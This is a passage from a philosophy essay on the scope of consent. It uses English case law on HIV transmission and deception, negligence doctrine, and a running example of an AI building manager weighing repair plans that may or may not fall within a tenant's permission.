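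One could defend the mismatch by saying that people who speak deliberately take responsibility for how others will understand them and can add any restriction they want, whereas someone who never meant to consent had no reason to add one. This argument works well enough for the Labrador, since the host could have mentioned breeds, but Blake saw nothing to clarify. A better reply in his case is that, because the stakes are high, Alex should have made sure that Blake understood. Checking would have revealed the mistake in most realistic versions of the story, but Woodard needs only one version in which it would not.

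Woodard also worries that the principle confuses the scope of consent with blamelessness. Perhaps the host never consented to a Labrador, and the friend seems innocent only because she had every reason to think she had permission. Woodard says that Dougherty doesn't explicitly consider this answer to the Mistake Objection, and that her own intuitions about such cases are not fine-grained enough to rule it out. Asking how the friend could justify herself does not help much, because people who act on misleading evidence can also say that they did as they should, given their evidence.

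In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger gives a reason not to settle for blamelessness. She imagines a world without consent, in which an operation is permissible only if the patient stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that would probably improve his life. He may be insincere or wrong about what he wants, so Beth might still wrong him however careful she is, and she could reasonably refuse to operate. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on that risk himself.

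If consent depended on a hidden intention, Beth would have to bear some of that risk again. Being blameless wouldn't remove it, because a person who makes an innocent mistake has still wronged someone and may owe compensation. Likewise, the host could demand that a friend pay to clean the sofa, even though the friend did just what she had been invited to do. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is ordinarily sufficient for consent, even without the matching intention, though she also argues for strict limits on what behaviour counts as communicating it.

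Her argument is convincing for summer homes and borrowed cars. But it means that the person who consents bears the consequences of misunderstandings, which is harder to accept when those consequences would be grave. The evidential account can partly allow for this by requiring better evidence when more is at stake.

Woodard's remaining complaint is that the principle gives poor guidance in real disputes. The parties would have to work out which evidence the consent-giver must reasonably accept, how burdensome it would have been to investigate, and how to balance conventions against history and personality. Dougherty's examples stipulate many of these facts, so readers know things that the people in a real dispute would not. Bromwich adds that the principle alone does not settle what counts as adequate investigation or as high stakes. Dougherty admits that the principle depends heavily on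 the notion of what someone must reasonably accept.

The rival accounts are not much easier to apply. To follow the Permissive Intention Principle, a friend has to work out what her host privately intended, and she can only do so from the same conventions, remarks and history. On the evidential account, she should simply ask while there is still time. The account is less helpful afterwards, when nobody asked and the two disagree about whether somebody should have.

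### Evidence of consent and consent itself

Ichikawa agrees that people ought to check, but thinks Dougherty is wrong to make what consent covers depend on this duty. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and her doctor is unsure whether she has understood. It would be natural to say that she may have consented, and that the doctor should find out. Under the Due Diligence Principle, the doctor should instead conclude that she has not consented to a biopsy, because the evidence is too weak. If the doctor then learns more about how she speaks and which medical terms she knows, the evidence may become strong enough, and her consent would then cover the biopsy even though she has done nothing more.

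Ichikawa prefers to separate whether someone has consented from whether the other person has made sure of it. In his example, a friend asks to use Ichikawa's back yard while he is away. Ichikawa nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out his words. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, but that the friend also has a duty to check, because the answer might have been "yes, but not tomorrow". If the friend has people over without checking, he is too cavalier about Ichikawa's property rights but does not violate them.

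Dougherty (2018), in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, had earlier defended a separate duty of this kind. If one person needs another's consent to do something, he owes it to her either not to do it or to investigate adequately whether she is willing. This *Duty of Due Diligence* is secondary because it governs how he makes sure he complies with his primary duty not to interfere with her. It is compatible with both mental and behavioural views of consent. If he breaches it, he wrongs her even if she is willing, because he has acted as though he would have gone ahead without her consent.

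A person can fulfil this duty even when the other has expressed nothing. In one of Dougherty's cases, Anya emails Brittney asking to borrow her car. Brittney decides to allow it but is distracted before she replies, and Camila secretly answers yes from Brittney's account. Anya has done all the checking that borrowing a car requires, although Brittney never communicated her decision.

The later principle has a partial defence against the biopsy case. Woodard thinks available evidence includes facts that the doctor could have used but had not noticed. If so, the patient's consent may have covered the biopsy from the start. This defence helps less in the back yard case, because the friend would have to get a new answer from Ichikawa.

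Ichikawa also raises an objection about people who have reason to fear prejudice. A doctor with a foreign degree works in an area where many patients are xenophobic, and she can't tell which of them would accept her. The principle seems to require her to investigate each patient's attitude. If she doesn't, it seems to imply that she operates without consent, even on patients who would not have minded. Dougherty could reply that local prejudice is not reliable evidence, because the doctor need not accept that it bears on what her own patient meant. Ichikawa's review largely leaves aside the requirement that evidence be reliable. But this reply relies even more heavily on what is reasonable, and Bromwich had already objected to that reliance.

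Ichikawa's separate duty seems the better account. It explains why the friend should have checked, without making the scope of a person's consent change as someone else learns about it. It also fits the Mistake Objection's lesson that what someone's words meant in context can settle what she permitted, even if the listener did not hear them properly.

### Two kinds of condition

Even when a consent-giver states a limit as a condition, it can be unclear what follows if the condition fails. Chadha distinguishes two possibilities. The condition may narrow the scope of the consent, so that the consent-giver waives only some of her rights. Or it may be a condition on *tokening* consent, that is, on performing an act of consent at all.

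For example, an owner who says "you may borrow my car, but only for short trips" has narrowed the scope of her consent. She has permitted short trips, whether or not her friend also takes a long one. In Chadha's example of the other kind, Aliyah tells Beau on Monday that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she consents to his entering her apartment on Friday. If he doesn't visit his mother, Aliyah has consented to nothing. The difference is clearest when the consent covers several things. If Aliyah had also offered Beau her bicycle on the same condition and he didn't visit his mother, he would have permission neither to take the bicycle nor to enter the apartment.

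Chadha gives two reasons to think people can consent conditionally in this way. One comes from other speech acts. Suppose a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." The philosopher Dorothy Edgington says that the doctor issues a command only if the patient is alive in the morning. If the doctor had instead issued an unconditional command to make it true that either the patient is dead or the nurse changes the bandages, the nurse could obey by killing the patient. If people can make commands and promises conditional in Edgington's sense, they can probably do the same with consent.

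The other reason concerns which rights people have. Chadha considers the *Conjunction Thesis*:

*If A has a right against its being the case that p, then for any q, A has a right against its being the case that both p and q.*

Anyone who accepts this can treat every condition as narrowing. Aliyah has a right against Beau's entering her apartment, so she also has a right against his entering after visiting his mother. She waives only this more specific right. But some people think we have rights only over what we can reasonably demand of others, or what is ours to decide. Whether Beau visits his mother is not obviously Aliyah's business, and if she lacks the more specific right, she cannot waive it. Yet it seems she can still make her consent depend on the visit, so there must be another way to do it.

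The distinction could matter in law. In the English case *Linekar*, a woman agreed to sex on the condition that the man pay her £25 afterwards, and he left without paying. The court held that her consent was legally valid. In the extradition case against Julian Assange, the court said that a jury could find no consent if a woman had made clear that she would consent to sex only with a condom and the man did not use one. Chadha argues that consent is missing in both kinds of case, but perhaps for different reasons. The condom requirement plausibly restricts what the woman permits, while payment may be a condition on her consenting at all. Chadha suggests that the law should therefore treat them as different offences.

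Ana's consent probably doesn't depend on the heating being fixed "by Friday evening". If it did, a technician who came on Thursday with her agreement but failed to fix the heating by Friday would turn out to have entered without her consent, which is hard to believe. Her deadline may limit what she permitted, so that a visit on Saturday needs a fresh agreement, or she may only have been telling the manager how urgent the repair is.

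### Ana's silence about the master key

When Ana told the manager to get her heating working, she pictured a visit at a time she had confirmed. On the mental account, whether she consented to Plan 2 depends on what she intended about other visits. If she meant "do whatever you normally do", her intention may include a visit in her absence. If she never considered that possibility, it is hard to find any intention to release the landlord from his duty not to send someone in while she was out. The manager cannot tell from her answer which is true.

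On the successful communication account, she consented to the visit only if the manager correctly understood her as allowing it. They may both have understood that somebody would have to come in, but nothing in their short exchange conveyed that he could come in with a master key while she was at work.

On the evidential account, more of the background matters. Ana gave an instruction, and for Dougherty an instruction can amount to consent even if the person giving it isn't thinking about duties. If technicians in her building normally let themselves in, and she thanked the landlord after the last two such visits, that supports Plan 2. If she has always arranged repairs for days when she is home, that counts against the plan, and an old email asking the landlord never to send anyone in her absence would count heavily against it. A human caretaker might have forgotten the email, but a manager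 that can search the building's correspondence could find it at once.

More data does not always mean more reliable evidence. Suppose the manager correctly predicted from Ana's sensor records that she would not mind a visit. She could still reasonably deny that her movements around her flat had any bearing on what she meant by "yes". The prediction would then not be reliable evidence on Dougherty's definition.

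If the background leaves the matter open, the manager has to decide whether to ask. Dougherty thinks adequate investigation depends on the stakes and on how burdensome it would be to find out more. Someone who already has good evidence may be able to stop if further enquiry would be onerous, but has to continue if it would be no burden. Anya could rely on an email about the car, because going to Brittney's office would have been excessive. Sending Ana a message would take the manager almost no effort, and it has until Friday, so on this standard it should ask about the key.

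We can't apply the standard to every detail, or the friend would have had to ask about Labradors and the manager would have to ask about the technician's overalls. Hurd's test suggests that the manager should ask only about steps that would ordinarily breach one of Ana's rights, and only if the evidence leaves open whether she has allowed them. Entering her home while she is out is such a step. Questions take up Ana's time, but one question about who may enter her flat is a small burden.

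Higher stakes call for more evidence, and sometimes for a particular kind. For sex, Dougherty requires clear and unambiguous evidence, and follows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in holding that it must come first-hand from the partner. Letting someone into an empty flat is less serious than sex but more serious than most loans of property. A reply from Ana's usual account would probably be enough, but Ben's assurance that she won't mind would not. If a pipe bursts and Ana does not answer, the landlord may be justified in sending someone in, but because of the danger rather than anything Ana said.

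Suppose the manager sends the technician in without asking. If Ana would have refused, the enhanced evidence excludes the visit, and the landlord has wronged her by entering without consent. If she would have agreed, Dougherty's two treatments of due diligence give different results. Under the later principle, the visit is still outside the scope of her consent because the evidence available on Thursday morning was too weak. Under the earlier duty, combined with a mental view of consent, she may have been willing all along, in which case her only complaint is that the landlord did not try to find out.

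The earlier duty never forces anyone to ask, because they can also comply by not doing the act. If the manager would rather not bring up the master key, it can choose Plan 1, in which Ana confirms a time before anyone comes.

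## Consent to outcomes, risks and side effects

Ana asked for a warm flat by Friday evening and didn't say how to warm it. On the simplest reading, she consented to exactly what she asked for, a state of her flat at a certain time, so any plan that ends in that state is within her consent. A consent set would then contain outcomes rather than acts. Hodges's view that people consent to situations also suggests this.

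### The case for end states

People often care about a result and hardly at all about the method. Someone who books a taxi to get to the airport by seven doesn't care which of two equally quick roads the driver takes. A patient who agrees to an ear operation wants to hear better, and would happily take a pill instead if it worked as well. If consent matters because it gives people control over their lives, it seems odd to attach it to the method, which is the part they care about least.

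Results are also easier to describe than methods. Ana can easily understand "20 °C at 18:00 on Friday" and check it with a thermometer. She may never have heard of a diverter valve, and a full account of what the manager would do to the building's pumps under Plan 3 could run to several pages. An outcome therefore looks like a better object of informed consent than a method she couldn't follow.

Whoever does the work also needs some freedom to choose the method. Suppose Ana had agreed only that a technician would replace a valve. He opens the boiler, finds that the pump has failed, not the valve, and has to stop and ask her. If she had consented to the result, a working boiler, he could have carried on. Specifying the method beforehand is even more limiting for a machine that compares thousands of ways to heat a flat, because the best way may be one that nobody has thought of.

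### Three plans, one Friday evening

All three of the manager's plans leave Ana's flat at 20 °C at 18:00 on Friday. If she consented only to that end state, she consented to all three plans equally. Yet Plan 1 wrongs nobody, and Plan 2 may wrong Ana. Plan 3 wrongs Ben if he has a right to the heat, and it probably wrongs Ana too, because the manager reads her sensor records.

A defender of end states can reply that Ana has no power to release anyone from a duty owed to Ben, so she could not permit taking his heat, whatever we think she consented to. The defender could also widen the end state to include the whole building, so that Ben's colder flat would count.

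Plan 2 is harder to deal with. By Friday evening the technician has gone and the master key is back on its hook. If he left no dirt behind, the building may be just as it would have been under Plan 1, apart from an entry in the manager's log. Including more in the end state does not help, because the plans differ in what happened on Thursday. The landlord may have wronged Ana without leaving a trace, like the borrower who returned the car with a full tank.

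Ana could ask for a state on Friday evening in which her flat is warm *and nobody has come in while she was out*. The second condition is about the days before, and nobody could verify it by inspecting the flat. She might add that nobody has read her sensor records, and that nobody has made Ben sit in the cold on Wednesday. If an outcome can include anything about how it came about, then different routes always produce different outcomes, and Ana is in effect consenting to trajectories. This is coherent, but each condition she adds reduces the two advantages of asking for an end state, which were that she could describe it without describing methods and that it left the method to the planner.

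She could stop after two or three clauses, as people usually do. But the clauses worth adding are mostly about acts that would otherwise breach somebody's rights, such as entering her home. We therefore have to know which acts need consent before we can know how to divide up the outcomes.

### Who may do what

An outcome also doesn't specify who has permission. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of consent, one agent consents to another's doing something to her, under some description. "My flat being warm" includes neither a second agent nor an action for that agent to take.

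A stranger could hear about Ana's trouble, pick her lock and repair the boiler properly. Her flat would be warm by Friday, but she would not have let him in. The weather could also turn warm and bring the flat to 20 °C without any repair. Ana would then have the outcome she asked for without anyone having used her permission.

Naming the agent, by saying that the landlord may bring it about that Ana's flat is warm, is an improvement. But bringing something about is itself an action, so Ana would be consenting to a very general type of action, described only by its result. It would still be unclear whether agreeing to the goal permits steps like entering her flat.

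End states do help limit a permission. Once the heating works on Thursday morning, the landlord cannot rely on Ana's answer to send in a second technician on Friday. He also cannot rely on it for a step that does not help fix the heating, such as reading a year of sensor records when the pump is broken.

### The act, the risk and the harm

Some duties, however, are about results. The landlord has a duty not to make Ana ill or ruin her furniture, whichever method he uses. Since nobody can be sure how a repair will turn out, she might permit any of three things: the technician's work on the boiler (an act), the chance that this work will harm her (a risk), and the harm itself.

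A patient who agrees to an amputation consents to the harm, because she knows she will lose her leg. A patient who agrees to a blood test normally consents to the needle and to a small risk of a bruise. She has not given the doctor permission to bruise her, so he would wrong her if he pinched her arm hard enough to leave the same mark.

Consent to an act does not depend on how things turn out. *The Scope of Consent* describes a woman whose casual partner went on to pester her. She had still consented to the sex, though not to the pestering. If a bad result could cancel consent afterwards, nobody could know at the time whether they were acting with permission.

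The harder problem is how far consent to an act extends to its risks. English courts have faced it in cases about infection.

### *Dica* and *Konzani*

Mohammed Dica, the defendant in the Court of Appeal case *R v Dica* (2004), had known since 1995 that he was HIV positive. He had unprotected sex with two women, and a jury accepted that he had infected both. Prosecutors charged him with recklessly inflicting grievous bodily harm under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861. They did not accuse him of rape or of infecting the women on purpose.

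Both women had been willing to have sex with Dica. He would have argued that he had told them about his condition and they went ahead anyway, which both would have strongly disputed. The trial judge ruled that it didn't matter whether they knew, because nobody could consent to such serious harm. The jury therefore never considered the question, and the judge sentenced Dica to eight years in prison.

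The Court of Appeal held that if Dica had concealed his condition, the women had still consented to sex, so he had not raped them. But they had not consented to the risk of infection, which they had no reason to suspect, so he had no defence to the charge. If they knew about his condition and accepted the risk, he did have a defence. The court quashed the convictions because the jury had not decided which of these had happened, and ordered a retrial.

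In effect, the trial judge had treated consent to a risk as if it were consent to the harm. Outside certain activities such as surgery and boxing, English law generally does not accept a victim's consent as a defence for someone who deliberately inflicts serious injury. But the Court of Appeal said that couples who have sex despite a known danger to health are prepared to run "the risk - not the certainty" of infection. Its examples were a Roman Catholic couple, one of whom has HIV, whose consciences forbid them to use condoms, and a couple who try for a baby although doctors have warned that a pregnancy could kill the woman. The judges thought that only Parliament could make such choices criminal. They noted that parents also take a risk when they kiss goodnight a child who has a serious contagious illness.

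The HIV Legal Network's *Dica summary* (2014) records that in *R v Konzani* (2005) the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that someone who knows the general risks of unprotected sex and agrees to it consents to those risks, even if her partner tells her nothing. The court in *Dica* had left this argument open by saying that the ultimate question was consent and not knowledge.

Feston Konzani infected three women without telling them he was HIV positive, and he accepted that he had known he might infect them. As Weait explains in *Knowledge, Autonomy and Consent*, the trial judge told the jury that consent to the risk was a defence only if the women gave it consciously or willingly. On appeal, Konzani's lawyers argued that he should also have a defence if he honestly believed they had consented, however unreasonable that belief was. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions and the ten-year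 sentence. It distinguished running a risk from consenting to it. Some of the women's evidence suggested they knew they were running a risk, but the court held that they could not consent to it while Konzani concealed that he was HIV positive. The court accepted that a partner might learn of a man's condition in another way, for example by meeting him in hospital while he was being treated for it.

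Weait thinks the distinction is faulty because a person who agrees to unprotected sex with someone whose HIV status she doesn't know arguably consents to the risk in doing so. He adds that in the court's examples of consent without disclosure, the woman learns of the man's condition from somebody or something else. The examples leave out a woman who suspects her partner is infected because she knows he used to inject drugs.

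One can defend the court on the ground that the woman agreed to a smaller risk than the one she faced. Suppose she assumes that one man in five hundred has HIV, while her partner knows that he has it. The chance that he will infect her is then five hundred times what she thinks it is. This defence weakens as her estimate approaches the true risk, so a rule that always requires disclosure seems too rigid for the woman who strongly suspects that her partner has HIV.

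Weait's other objections concern punishment. If only people who know their status can be guilty, some may avoid getting tested. Someone who has exposed a partner may also be afraid to tell her in time for emergency treatment. These are serious reasons against using the criminal law, but they do not show that the women permitted the risk.

### Lies about consequences

The same division between an act and its consequences can count against the person who was deceived. In *R v Lawrance* (2020), a woman agreed to unprotected sex after a man told her twice that night that he had had a vasectomy. The next morning he admitted in a message that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had a termination. A jury convicted him on two counts of rape, but the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions. It held that she had agreed to the physical act without restriction, and that his lie concerned only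 its risks and consequences.

The trial judge had called this distinction "artificial", since people use condoms and vasectomies for the same purpose. The Court of Appeal nevertheless distinguished the case from those in which a man secretly does not wear a condom, because that changes the physical act. It also relied on *R v B*, in which a man had not disclosed that he had HIV. The judges in that case said that the sex was still consensual but that the consent did not cover infection.

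*Lawrance* is about what counts as rape, and the man still wronged the woman even if he did not rape her. She had released him from his duty not to have sex with her, but not from a duty not to expose her, by lying, to a risk of pregnancy she had told him she did not want to take. This complaint is easy to miss if we ask only whether "she consented", without separating the act from the risk.

### Assumption of risk

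In negligence law, the doctrine of voluntary assumption of risk concerns people who knowingly expose themselves to danger. It is also called *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "no wrong is done to a willing person". If it applies, a person injured by someone else's carelessness recovers nothing. Gardner (2023), in *Rethinking Risk-Taking*, distinguishes it from ordinary consent, which authorises a particular interference such as a touch. In *Morris v Murray*, a man went flying with a drunken pilot, and the court held that he had accepted the risk of injury from the pilot's negligence. Gardner points out that the man would hardly have said yes if the pilot had asked, "may I injure you by crashing the aircraft?"

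Courts do not treat knowledge of a risk as sufficient for consent to it. e-lawresources' *Smith v Baker & Sons* describes a man who held a drill in place while a crane swung stones overhead. He knew this was dangerous and complained, but kept working, and a stone fell on his head. According to e-lawresources' *Volenti non fit injuria*, the House of Lords recognised in 1891 that a worker in this position has not truly agreed to give up his legal rights.

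Knowing that an activity can injure you is also different from accepting that someone may be careless. In *Wooldridge v Sumner*, a galloping horse at a show knocked down a man at the edge of the course. He lost because the rider had not breached any duty to him. But e-lawresources' *Wooldridge v Sumner* reports that the court said the defence requires consent to the breach of duty, not merely to the risk of injury. People can give such consent. Gardner cites *Blake v Galloway*, where the court held that the claimant had accepted the risk of a flying piece of bark hitting him, even if someone threw it without reasonable care. But nobody thinks that pedestrians give up their claims against negligent drivers by crossing a road, even though they know that some drivers are negligent.

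Gardner would abolish the defence. She argues that people with little money or power accept dangers because they have few alternatives, and that courts have not examined closely enough what makes their agreement genuine. In *Dann v Hamilton*, a young woman accepted a lift from a driver she knew had been drinking. She could have taken a bus for twopence, but that meant crossing London alone at ten to midnight. Parliament has already excluded the defence for passengers in road accidents, and it has barred contract terms that exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. In many cases, Gardner prefers *contributory negligence*, which reduces a claimant's compensation to reflect their share of the responsibility.

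One advantage of her proposal is that a finding about consent does not settle every question. A passenger may have been foolish to get into the car, and perhaps should bear part of the loss, without having permitted the driver to injure her. Jonas Haeg draws a related distinction in an abstract for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminarium in Practical Philosophy* (2022). It may be easier to justify harming someone who accepted a risk of harm, but Haeg does not think her acceptance makes an *unjustified* harm any less wrongful.

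### Who saw the side effect coming

The infection cases depended on a difference in what two people knew, and it is useful to sort side effects the same way. Both parties may foresee a side effect, or only the consent-receiver may, or neither. A side effect needs consent only if causing it would otherwise breach a duty to the consent-giver. For example, a technician who foresees that Ana will dislike his aftershave does not have to warn her.

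Suppose both of them know the technician will have to turn off her water for an hour. If Ana agrees to the repair on that basis, he does not wrong her by turning it off, and he is not to blame for the inconvenience. She bears any loss that results, unless she and the landlord have agreed otherwise. It matters that she agreed to the interruption and did not merely foresee it. If she had told the manager that she needed water that afternoon and the technician turned it off anyway, she would be in the same position as the man under the crane. Her agreement also covers the interruption only as they both understood it, so if the technician forgets to turn the water back on before he leaves, he wrongs her and the landlord should pay for any loss.

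Now suppose that only the manager knows the repair will release soot that stains carpets, and the manager says nothing. Ana has permitted the repair but not the damage to her carpet, just as the women in *Dica* would have consented to sex but not to the risk of infection if the defendant had concealed his condition. The landlord wrongs her, and he is to blame because he put the manager in charge. He should pay for the carpet.

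The manager's silence might also undermine Ana's consent to the repair itself. In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) discusses a company that sells farmers a special maize seed without telling them that it will make their land uncultivable within five years. He thinks we tend to regard consent as ineffective if someone has deliberately withheld information, but not if the consent-giver's ignorance is her own fault. He explains the difference by saying that deliberate withholding violates the consent-giver's rights. The quality of the decision can't explain it, since either kind of ignorance can lead to an equally bad decision. If the manager hid the soot to get Ana to say yes, then plausibly she did not validly consent to the repair either. If the manager simply failed to mention the soot, it seems better to follow *R v B* and say that her consent to the repair stands but does not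 cover the soot.

Sometimes the consent-receiver discloses a side effect and the consent-giver fails to take it in. Dougherty notes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts about what they are agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a patient who neglects a simple explanation that she could have followed. Some philosophers think it is enough that she had a fair opportunity to understand. Even so, a doctor who notices the misunderstanding should explain it again. If the manager sends Ana a clear warning about soot and she doesn't read it, she has little to complain about. But if her reply shows that she has misunderstood the warning, the manager should explain it.

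In the remaining case, nobody foresaw the harm. The technician works carefully, but the vibration breaks a pipe with a hidden flaw, and water ruins Ana's books. He is not to blame, but he may still have wronged her, because people can commit wrongs innocently. Manson imagines someone who switches on her bedroom light without knowing that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb under a school. She has killed people unjustly, but she is blameless.

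But nobody had permitted that woman to do anything to the children, whereas Ana had permitted the repair. Everyone who consents to an act knows that it may have effects that neither party can predict. It seems reasonable to say that Ana accepted this possibility and that the technician did not wrong her. In *Dica*, by contrast, according to the prosecution, the defendant could predict the risk but the women could not.

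Who should pay for the books is a separate question. If a friend had repaired the boiler as a favour, perhaps Ana should bear the loss herself. But the landlord owns the pipes, collects rent for the flat and can spread the cost of rare accidents over the whole building, so there is a good case for making him pay even though nobody is at fault.

He can't claim that a side effect was unforeseen if his manager merely failed to look for it. A human caretaker might have had no way to know about the flaw in the pipe, but the manager may have pressure readings that would have revealed it. A planner that can predict more will foresee more side effects that no one else foresees, and fewer will be bad luck. There is also the problem of how many of these side effects it should ask about.

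### A one-in-twenty chance of a cold night

Suppose Ana has been keeping warm with an electric heater. Under Plan 1, the technician comes on Thursday afternoon and must work on the heater's circuit. In 95% of such repairs, the heating is running by the evening. In the other 5%, the circuit stays off until Friday morning and the tenant spends a night without heat. Either way, Ana's flat will be at 20 °C at 18:00 on Friday. If she had consented only to that end state, her consent would permit the cold night even if it were certain.

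Let a night without heat cost Ana £80, the price of a hotel room. The expected cost of the risk to her is then

*0.05 × £80 = £4.*

The technician could avoid the risk by setting up a temporary power supply, which would cost the landlord £20.

First, suppose that the manager tells Ana about the 5% chance and she accepts it. If the technician is careful but she has a cold night anyway, the landlord has not wronged her and nobody is to blame. Her acceptance doesn't by itself mean that she must pay for the hotel. CLIC's *Voluntary assumption of risk (volenti non fit injuria)*, a guide to Hong Kong law, lists the claimant's agreement to release the defendant from legal responsibility as a requirement of that defence, separate from accepting the risk. Ana may likewise accept the chance of a cold night and still expect the landlord to pay for her room if her lease obliges him to keep the flat heated.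 If nothing in the lease or their agreement requires him to pay, she must pay for it herself. Her acceptance would also count for less if the manager had not told her about the temporary supply, because she would have chosen the risky repair over no repair without knowing that a safe one was possible.

Suppose the manager knows about the 5% chance and does not mention it. If the night is cold, the landlord has wronged Ana, is to blame, and should pay the £80. If all goes well, there is nothing to compensate. Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk wrongs them if no harm results, and the charge in *Dica* required actual harm. But Dougherty holds that people have a duty to investigate whether others are willing. On that view, Ana has a complaint either way, because the manager went ahead without finding out whether she was willing to take the chance.

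The landlord might propose to say nothing and pay for hotel rooms when repairs go wrong. That would cost him £4 per repair on average instead of £20, and a tenant who values a warm night at £80 would lose no money. But the manager doesn't know how much a warm night matters to Ana, and can't find out without telling her about the risk. If she has a newborn baby, she might put the cost of a night without heat at £500, which makes the expected cost £25 and the temporary supply worth buying. The two options cost the same if she values the night at £20 ÷ 0.05 = £400. Even if she values it at less than that, she was entitled to decide whether to accept the risk.

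Suppose Ana accepted the 5% chance of a cold night, but the technician carelessly skips a test, which raises the chance to 20%. If the night is cold, the probability that his carelessness caused it is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Ana agreed only to the risk of a careful repair, so the landlord should not be able to use her acceptance as a defence.

If the manager orders the same careful repair in a hundred flats, it can expect five cold nights. If the repairs are independent, the probability that nobody goes without heat is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The landlord can be almost certain that somebody will be cold, although he doesn't know who. A tenant who accepted a one-in-twenty chance has still accepted only that, however many other flats are repaired. If the landlord told none of the tenants about the risk, he cannot call the cold nights bad luck, because he knew to expect them and the tenants did not.

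## Whether agreeing to a goal permits the means

Ana approved a goal and left the means to the AI manager. Her answer did not mention the master key in Plan 2, or the sensor records and Ben's heat in Plan 3, so she has permitted the manager to use them only if consent to a goal covers some of the means of reaching it.

### Aquinas on ends and means

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote an article of his *Summa Theologiae* titled *Whether consent is directed to the end or to the means?* He answers that consent, properly speaking, is only to means. On his account, a person first grasps and desires an end, then deliberates about how to reach it, and finally desires a means. To consent is to embrace the conclusion of that deliberation, and people deliberate only about means. Their attitude to the last end, which they want for its own sake, is simple willing rather than consent.

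Aquinas holds that we consent to means, not to the end they serve. He rejects the argument that we must consent even more to the end because we consent to the means for its sake. Willing the end, he says, is something greater than consent, just as grasping first principles is something higher than knowing what follows from them. He also distinguishes consent to means from choice, since a person may find several means that would work, consent to each of them, and only afterwards choose one by preferring it to the rest.

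He is describing assent within one person's own deliberation, not permission given to another person. His article does not discuss releasing anyone from a duty, so it cannot be used to settle whether Ana permitted a visit with the master key. But it does help to show what changes when someone delegates. A person who plans for herself considers the means before she embraces them. When Ana delegates, she has the end but the manager deliberates about the means, so she considers the means it chooses only if it asks her.

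### Four closure principles

Mathematicians call a set *closed* under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set never leads outside it. Adding two even numbers always gives an even number, for example, so the even numbers are closed under addition. A *closure principle* for consent is a rule by which consent to one thing counts as consent to whatever it requires or entails. Suppose that a consent-giver agrees to a consent-receiver's bringing about a goal *G*. Here are four principles about what else she has consented to:

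- *Any means*: every act by which he could bring about *G*.
- *Necessary means*: every act without which he cannot bring about *G*.
- *Known necessary means*: every act that they both know to be necessary for *G*.
- *Customary means*: every act by which people customarily bring about goals like *G*.

Each of the principles about necessity is weaker than the one above it, because it covers fewer acts. The customary principle is also weaker than *any means*, but we can't rank it against the other two, because a customary means may be avoidable and a necessary one may be new.

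Agreeing to a goal does not permit every means of reaching it. If a woman asks her flatmate to make sure she gives up smoking, she has not permitted him to search her bags, read her messages to find out who gives her cigarettes, or lock her in her room for a week, though any of these might work. Treating her request as consent to *any means* would leave a planner free to find the best method, and it seems to match what people mean by "I don't care how you do it", but it would also permit all three.

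*Necessary means* avoids this result, since there are gentler ways to help someone stop smoking. One can also argue that permitting a goal while forbidding the only way to reach it amounts to permitting nothing. But suppose a man agrees that a hospital should cure his sister's leukaemia, not knowing that the only treatment that would work is a transplant of his own bone marrow. If he came in for a knee operation and the doctors took some marrow while he was unconscious, his agreement to the goal would not justify their taking it.

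The man's ignorance explains why. Hyams holds that an act counts as consent only if the person knows what she is consenting to, unless her ignorance is negligent. Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, quotes a similar requirement from the Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld. On her view, a person genuinely consents to being used as a means only if he knows what end he will serve, and also how he will be used and what this will demand of him.

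The consent-receiver can also cause a means to become necessary. Suppose the manager could have booked a visit for Wednesday evening, when Ana was at home, but didn't. By Friday morning Ana is at work, and using the master key is the only way to meet her deadline. Under the *necessary means* principle, the manager has gained permission to use the key by delaying.

*Known necessary means* is much more plausible. A patient who agrees to surgery on her middle ear, knowing that the surgeon must cut to reach it, has permitted the cut. She intends to permit it, the surgeon understands this, and the evidence supports his interpretation, so all three accounts that Dougherty compares count this as consent. The principle fails if the consent-giver has ruled out the means. Suppose Ana says, "Get my heating working by Friday, but nobody comes in while I'm out", although she and the manager both know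 that she will be out all week. The principle implies that she has consented to the entry she forbade. A better reading is that the manager lacks the permission it needs to reach the goal, and should tell her so. Similarly, if a patient agrees to an operation but refuses the blood transfusion that she and the surgeon both know it requires, he may decline to operate but may not give her the blood.

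We could save the principle by adding "unless she has excluded it". But then knowing that a step is necessary is only good evidence that she meant to permit it, and that evidence is outweighed if she makes clear that she didn't.

People can agree to things in few words because they assume the customary means will be used. Manson remarks in *The Scope of Consent* that a shopkeeper who hears "five red apples" does not ask whether the customer wants rotten ones, or wants him to throw them at her. Custom also narrows what people permit. If a man asks a woman whether he may kiss her and she says yes, he may kiss her then, but he can't leave the room, come back twenty years later and rely on her answer.

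The law of agency, which deals with people who act on another's behalf, has a comparable rule. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent has *implied authority* to do what he "reasonably understands" the task to require. An employee told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. If his employer sets a limit of $100 and he spends $150, he may have to pay the other $50 himself.

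The customary principle fails for customs that only one party knows about. Suppose surgeons at a hospital customarily let students practise internal examinations on anaesthetised patients. A patient who has never heard of this custom does not permit the examination by agreeing to an operation, even if the custom is old and every surgeon there follows it. The principle should therefore apply only to customs that both parties know, and it needs the same exception for anything the consent-giver has excluded.

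### Lending a car and warming a flat

An owner who lends out a car for the weekend permits the borrower to burn fuel and turn left. The borrower can't drive without using energy, and they both know it. He could make three right turns instead of each left turn, but people don't normally drive that way. The principles about known necessity and shared custom therefore give the right results here, but the example doesn't show that permission for a goal generally extends to the steps towards it.

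But turning left is part of using the car, rather than a means to using it. The owner has already made an exception to her right against other people's using the car, and she has no additional right against left turns. Suppose instead that the borrower finds the tank empty and pays for petrol with £40 that the owner had left in the glove compartment. Spending it is a means to driving the car, but the money falls under a different right.

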